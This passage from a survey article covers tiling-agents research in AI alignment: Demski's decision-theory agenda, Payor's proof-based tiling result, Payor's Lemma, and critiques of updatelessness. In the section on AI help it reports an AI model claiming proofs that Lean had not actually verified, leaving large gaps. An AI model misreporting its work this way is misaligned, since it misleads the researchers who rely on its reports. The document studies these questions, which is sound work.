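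*Understanding Trust* addresses an easier question that leaves out self-improvement, which was part of the original problem. Its agent already finds the action with the highest expected utility, and thinking uses none of its resources, so it has no use for a better planner. The theorems explain why such an agent would not tamper with its decisions, but not how a limited agent could recognise a better successor.

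The newer theorems also drop the safety condition that the 2013 work placed on each action, such as the plant's pressure limit. They preserve the agent's way of deciding along with whatever utility function it has, so they would protect a harmful goal as well as a good one. *Understanding Trust* acknowledges that a desirable property will not usually tile in isolation, so anyone who wants the pressure limit to last has to show that the whole design around it will last too.

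In November 2024, Demski told a reader that he had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results looked strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He also thought maximising expected value was a better model of how agents behave. He preferred to prove safety properties of a system as a whole, show that those properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false.

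That last check matters most for results with this many assumptions, and it has hardly begun. But a theorem at least states its assumptions openly, so people can challenge them. Demski argues that past observation is an especially poor guide to how intelligent agents will behave, since they can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose.

### An updateless agent with limited time to think

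The largest unfinished part is logical uncertainty, which Demski now prefers to call computational uncertainty. UDT relies on its prior, and the natural prior for an agent that has not finished thinking is the early state of a logical inductor. Those early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that acts on them is relying on the beliefs it held when it knew least.

A variant of the coin toss shows what Demski would like to happen instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If 95 out of 100 come up heads, the chance of heads on the real toss is about 94 percent.

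- If Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, paying has an expected value of about −$3.50, and UDT refuses. It pays whenever the chance of heads is below 10/11.
- If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT pays, exactly as it would with a fair coin.

So UDT uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski hopes that a UDT agent could treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting as if it had updated on them unless it has a good reason not to. That would keep a bad starting point from doing much harm.

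For this, he needs to define what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer. He uses the agent's complete list of current beliefs. But a sentence stating the whole list is far longer than any sentence to which a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability. Eisenstat's unpublished construction, Bayesian Logical Induction, adds rules for these long sentences so that each change of belief becomes an ordinary update on "my beliefs are now such-and-such". The rules need strengthening because they still allow an agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change. Soto proposed adding a rule that an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, even the very long ones.

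In December 2024 Demski believed he was close to combining UDT with logical uncertainty. Three months later, *Understanding Trust* only conjectured that conditions like these would be enough. It also reported that his earlier attempt with Soto had produced a version of UDT that was "not a very good one", with no tiling theorem.

### Values, stakeholders and concepts

Even a complete solution would assume that the agent knows what it wants. Demski's starting point for dropping this assumption is *open-minded updatelessness*. An ordinary UDT agent is loyal to a prior it knows, while an open-minded one is meant to be loyal to a prior it does not yet know. Demski wants to extend this to unknown values. In the assistance games used in Stuart Russell's approach to alignment, a machine learns what a person wants, but the person must already know what that is. Demski hopes to model an AI that serves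 people who are unsure of their own values.

He also wants tiling to hold for safe ways of pursuing an imperfect goal. One is quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one. This guards against extreme actions that look good only because the goal is slightly wrong. But an agent that fully believed in its goal would have reason to remove the random step.

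With several stakeholders, the AI has to weigh conflicting values. Andrew Critch studied agents of this kind and showed that they reach outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Demski considers this guarantee too weak, since such an outcome may still be catastrophic for one party. He would add ideas of fairness from bargaining and voting theory, and would ask how easily a party could gain by misstating its values.

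All of this assumes that the people and the AI describe the world in the same terms. If an AI comes to understand the world through new concepts, a constraint written in the old ones may no longer have a clear meaning. In 2024 Demski called his ideas on this "rather murky and speculative". One was to let new stocks, representing new concepts, enter the market in logical induction.

By the end of 2025 Demski was more hopeful, mostly because of *condensation*, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which he reviewed in detail during his month of daily posts. He thought researchers might soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a formalism that allows for changes of concept from the start. They would then have to study those changes near the beginning of the programme, rather than late in it as his 2024 plan had proposed.

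### The planned next theorem

For his project at MATS, Demski set UDT aside and returned to agents that update. He proposes to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when one should trust the other. The result would be a theorem about people trusting AI, and the two ILIAD papers are only preparation for it.

An updating agent still fails Omega's bargain, so a theorem of this kind will have to exclude such cases or allow for the failure. Either limitation may be minor. *Understanding Trust* points out that UDT behaves like an updating agent when its action in one situation has a negligible effect on how likely other situations are and on how well things go in them. The bargain breaks this condition because the payment on tails depends on what the agent does on heads.

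Trust between two different inductors looks harder. A logical inductor can trust its own later beliefs, within limits, because they come from the same process run for longer. Separate inductors that receive the same proofs will eventually agree on whatever the proofs settle, but they may differ permanently on the rest. Much of what people would want to ask an AI, including what they value, may be impossible to settle by proof.

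## Responses from other researchers and James Payor's 2025 proof

Payor kept working with formal proof after Demski had switched to probabilities. Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, published in May 2025, changes what a proof-based agent has to prove so that the agent comes to trust a copy of itself. The problem it addresses comes from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the LessWrong user cousin_it.

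Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. Its designers want it to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, as long as every chain of successors keeps taking the chocolate. Taking the chocolate stands for any property that should last, such as the plant's pressure limit.

### Why the obvious program rejects its own copy

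A program is *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. The obvious design, called Bot here, takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y when it finds a proof in T that Y is good. An outsider who trusts T can see that Bot is good, because it accepts only good programs.

Bot itself cannot prove this. To accept its own copy it would need a proof that, for every program Y,

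□good(Y) → good(Y).

For a Y that refuses chocolate, T can prove that Y is not good, so the formula would amount to T proving its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent, which is the Löbian obstacle again in a very small setting.

Payor's remedy is to call a program *new-good* if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is new-good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about provability, which Gödel's technique allows. NewBot takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is new-good.

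NewBot can accept its own copy. It takes the chocolate, so only the condition on successors remains. That condition now reads "if T proves that Y is new-good, then T proves that Y is new-good", which is trivially true.

The 2013 paper's rule about "acceptable" actions failed because a proof of acceptability could replace actual safety. Payor's definition also requires each program to take the chocolate, so a program that refuses it cannot be new-good.

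NewBot accepts Bot and every successor that Bot would have accepted. But it has no guarantee in advance that all later programs will take the chocolate, only that each will come with a proof. Concluding from those proofs that the programs will take the chocolate requires assuming that T proves only truths, which the designers can do but NewBot cannot.

Payor suspects that the length of proofs explains the difference. Bot needed one proof of fixed length to show that all future proofs could be trusted, however long they were, whereas NewBot needs only to show that some proof will exist whenever a successor appears. Payor acknowledged having no precise explanation of why this works, and hoped it did not depend on the successors searching for proofs in the same way.

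### The limits of the result

Payor called the solution brittle and gave an example. Suppose a program accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is provably new-good. Someone who trusts T would consider this program harmless, but NewBot rejects it. To accept it, T would have to prove that any statement it can prove to be provable is in fact provable. If Y refuses chocolate, Löb's theorem implies that T would then prove its own inconsistency. NewBot therefore still lacks general trust in its own proof system. Payor would like a better theory of self-knowledge from which the remedy follows naturally, without having to be designed by hand for each problem.

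NewBot also can never approve a successor more permissive than itself. Cousin_it's post describes an earlier program that "Wei", presumably Wei Dai, proposed by email. That program always takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y also takes the chocolate and accepts only successors the program itself would accept. NewBot follows the same rule, because it accepts a program exactly when T proves that program new-good. A successor using PA+1 might recognise safe programs that a NewBot using PA cannot, so NewBot would have to reject it. Unlike the chain from PA+100, Payor's chain does not grow weaker with each handover, but it cannot grow stronger.

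Payor credited a user called Giles with proposing the idea 13 years earlier. One commenter objected that a self-referential definition like this usually has infinitely many solutions, so a program would trust its exact copy but not a variant built on another solution. The commenter then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent. The theorem is usually an obstacle to trust between agents, but here it lets the program trust the variants too.

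Another commenter suggested tolerating a small chance of failure at each generation, with the chances shrinking fast enough that the whole chain would almost certainly stay safe. Payor agreed that realistic systems might need this, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities. A logical inductor's beliefs become sensible in the long run but may be wrong before then. Payor expects that whatever works with probabilities can also work in logic once researchers find what is missing.

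### Payor's Lemma

Payor's Lemma, an older and better-known result, states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (March 2023), Critch explained it by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. By the lemma, if verified trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, they will.

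Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the proof needs no specially built self-referential sentence.

1. If x is true, so is □x → x. T can prove this, and provability carries across implications, so T proves □x → □(□x → x).
2. By assumption, T proves □(□x → x) → x. Together with step 1, this gives □x → x.
3. Since T has proved □x → x, it can also prove □(□x → x).
4. Applying the assumption again, T proves x.

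The lemma arose from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Researchers had written programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will, and Löb's theorem guarantees that two such programs cooperate. Payor found this unsatisfying as a model of choice, and preferred programs that each cooperate when they can prove that the others would cooperate in return. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (February 2023), Critch used the lemma to prove cooperation in a group, with proofs about three times more efficient than those that use Löb's theorem.

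Demski's agents reason with probabilities, so they don't need the lemma to avoid the Löbian obstacle. He wants it for cooperation between agents, which he told a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* he expects to matter in future tiling results. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), he explained why Löb's theorem is a poor basis for this cooperation. The theorem implies that an agent can trust its belief in a statement only if it already believes the statement. That fails for probabilities, because a forecaster can be confident that an estimate of one in a hundred is accurate. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile, because whether it succeeds can depend on which of two proof systems an agent uses, even if the agent is confident that both are sound.

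Demski thought the lemma looked much easier to adapt to probabilities, but he had not yet found a way to use it for decisions in general. Critch's rule requires a game with a predefined notion of cooperation. Demski tried to construct a procedure to search for good actions in any problem. With ordinary provability, his candidate is closely related to the procedure based on Löb's theorem, but that relation depends on Löb's theorem and so does not hold for probabilities. He was not sure he had found the right analogy.

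There has been some progress on extending the lemma to probabilistic logic. According to the title of a November 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, a self-referential probabilistic logic "admits" the lemma. But a probabilistic version would still not give an agent a way to choose.

### Fixing the top level of learning

A reader of Demski's agenda asked whether so much theory about self-modification was necessary. The reader suggested that developers could keep the highest level of a system's learning algorithm fixed and let the AI it produces become very powerful. The reader thought good behaviour might be easier to establish for such systems, and gave current deep learning as an example.

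Demski asked how anyone could be confident that such a system would not go on to improve itself fully. If developers do not know what algorithm training has produced, they cannot rule out agents inside it "which have opinions about recursive self-improvement". They also could not rely on proofs about what the system eventually converges to, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The reader replied that good enough guarantees would also show that any misaligned parts were too contained to start improving themselves, but doubted that people could work out the necessary training within two decades.

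Demski's answer is a convincing reason not to take the fixed level for granted, but it does not show that tiling theorems would help with those inner agents. His theorems describe an agent whose decision rule is known, and an agent that emerged unnoticed in training might follow any rule.

Another reader suggested a more concrete experiment. Researchers would take a program that plays a simple game such as tic-tac-toe perfectly, alter its code slightly so that it plays worse, and give the altered program a way to modify itself. Since its objective has not changed, it should try to restore the original code. Researchers could then widen the gap between the two programs. The experiment would test whether a limited agent can recognise a better successor, which *Understanding Trust* does not address.

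### Soto's case against updatelessness

Soto's criticism appeared in February 2024, before Demski announced the agenda, but concerns the decision theory at its centre. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto drew on joint work with Demski to argue that no fully satisfactory form of updatelessness is in sight. Agents act better when they use what they learn, but others can sometimes exploit the fact that an agent's actions depend on what it learns.

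Soto's example was the game of Chicken, in which two players can each be aggressive or yield, and both suffer badly if both are aggressive. A player who yields to aggression avoids the conflict, but an opponent who knows this will always be aggressive. Each player therefore has a reason to commit to aggression early, even before thinking much about the other. If both do, they get the conflict both wanted to avoid. UDT may not prevent this, because it follows the prior, which may favour an early commitment.

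Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and conceded that the post had sometimes caricatured such agents as scared to learn. The difficulty was deciding when an action should depend on new information, since agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. Greater intelligence may not solve this, just as improving a Go program helps it beat people but not copies of itself.

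One commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on its own calculations but not on its observations, so that thinking would never leave it worse off by its own standards. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some bargains that depend on mathematical facts, but suggested that it could recover them by committing in advance, for example by building another agent. An agent that builds a different kind of agent to get a better result has failed to tile, so the compromise may be sensible in practice but gives up part of what Demski wanted to prove.

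Soto also thought that open-minded updatelessness did not remove the trade-off and only helped identify which partial commitments were likely to be beneficial. A commenter defended it, arguing that the policy's own standard would allow an agent to stop following it if the agent had a specific reason to expect harm from it.

Soto's argument weakens the case for wanting the rule to last. It does not refute the theorems in *Understanding Trust*, because an agent may have no reason to change a rule even if that rule serves it badly among other agents.

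In a separate exchange under the post, one commenter questioned whether stability is a good test of rationality. Under sophisticated choice, a theory from philosophy, an agent plans around what it knows it will later do. Such an agent refuses to pay in Omega's bargain but never departs from its own plan, so it is consistent in the usual academic sense. Another commenter answered that before the coin toss, the agent would still turn itself into one that pays, if it could. The first commenter agreed that the theory might undermine itself in this way, and pointed to a philosophical literature on "self-recommending" decision theories going back at least to 1982. When Soto explained stability as not needing commitments, the same commenter asked why lacking it should count as a fault, a judgement that already assumes rational agents should tile.

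### Whether there is enough time

The most practical objection is that powerful AI may arrive before this theory is of any use. This concern led MIRI to close its team, and Demski accepts much of it. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that tiling results had "a long way to go" before they could offer concrete advice that was not already obvious. He still thought that more people should work on them and that focused attention could bring significant improvements.

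He has also hedged against the theory coming too late. His MATS page describes a second, more speculative but nearer-term line of research, in which he tries to guess what advice engineers could draw from a finished theory. He reported in *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026) that he had written up some of these ideas and found someone interested in testing them. Such guesses could be useful early, but they lack the theorems that were supposed to justify the advice.

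### Help from AI

AI could weaken this objection by speeding up the theoretical work. In early 2025, however, Demski considered models worse than useless for tiling because they produced proofs that looked good but were wrong. He expected that more reliable models could help formalise ideas and prove conjectures.

By 2026 Demski was using AI models heavily. In *What comes with cheap math?*, he described two months of "vibe research" with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors, done mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They adapted philosophical results on when to defer to another's judgement into an abstract criterion of trustworthiness, then examined which proposals met it. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

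Demski asked Claude to check everything in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. He had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. He questioned Claude about them and studied the ordinary mathematical versions. This exposed large gaps several times between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified. He could not say confidently that this was faster than working alone, but he felt that Claude had passed a tipping point at which he could always keep making progress.

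AI provers soon became much more capable. Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that in August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Invented proofs are therefore a much smaller obstacle than in early 2025, particularly when Lean checks the result.

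Tiling depends at least as much on choosing the right assumptions as on proving what follows from them. Lean can check that a conclusion follows, but not whether the assumptions describe a realistic agent. It would accept the first theorem for UDT 1.0 in *Understanding Trust*, even though the paper's coauthors considered the theorem's central assumption unjustifiable. Demski warned that AI makes it easier to fool oneself with impressive mathematics, and called human discernment the remaining bottleneck. His model with Berns ignores updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions. He expected to need at least a couple more weeks to write a rough draft in his own words.

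### How much attention the work received

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page gives points, which reflect readers' votes, and comment counts for most of the relevant posts.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's announcement of the 2013 paper | June 2013 | 88 | 259 |
| Demski on leaving MIRI | August 2024 | 266 | 19 |
| Demski's call for collaborators | November 2024 | 64 | 15 |
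| Demski's first lecture announcement | January 2025 | 38 | 14 |
| Payor's tiling result | May 2025 | 73 | 9 |

Readers gave Demski's news about losing his job four times as many points as his research plan. That suggests goodwill towards him more than interest in tiling, though votes are weak evidence of either. The fall in comments since 2013 is more informative, because comments contain objections and suggestions. Soto's criticism drew more discussion than any of the recent tiling posts, with 128 points and 43 comments according to Soto's list of posts. A LessWrong moderator selected it for wider promotion but doubted some of its descriptions of updatelessness.

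A survey of technical AI safety covering the year to November 2025 gave tiling agents a separate entry, which listed four outputs among the survey's roughly 800 links. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and did not judge whether the theorems were useful. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* engages most closely with the technical work. It identifies four places where the main theorem of *Understanding Trust* assumes unlimited logical knowledge and replaces these assumptions with a single condition on a logical inductor.
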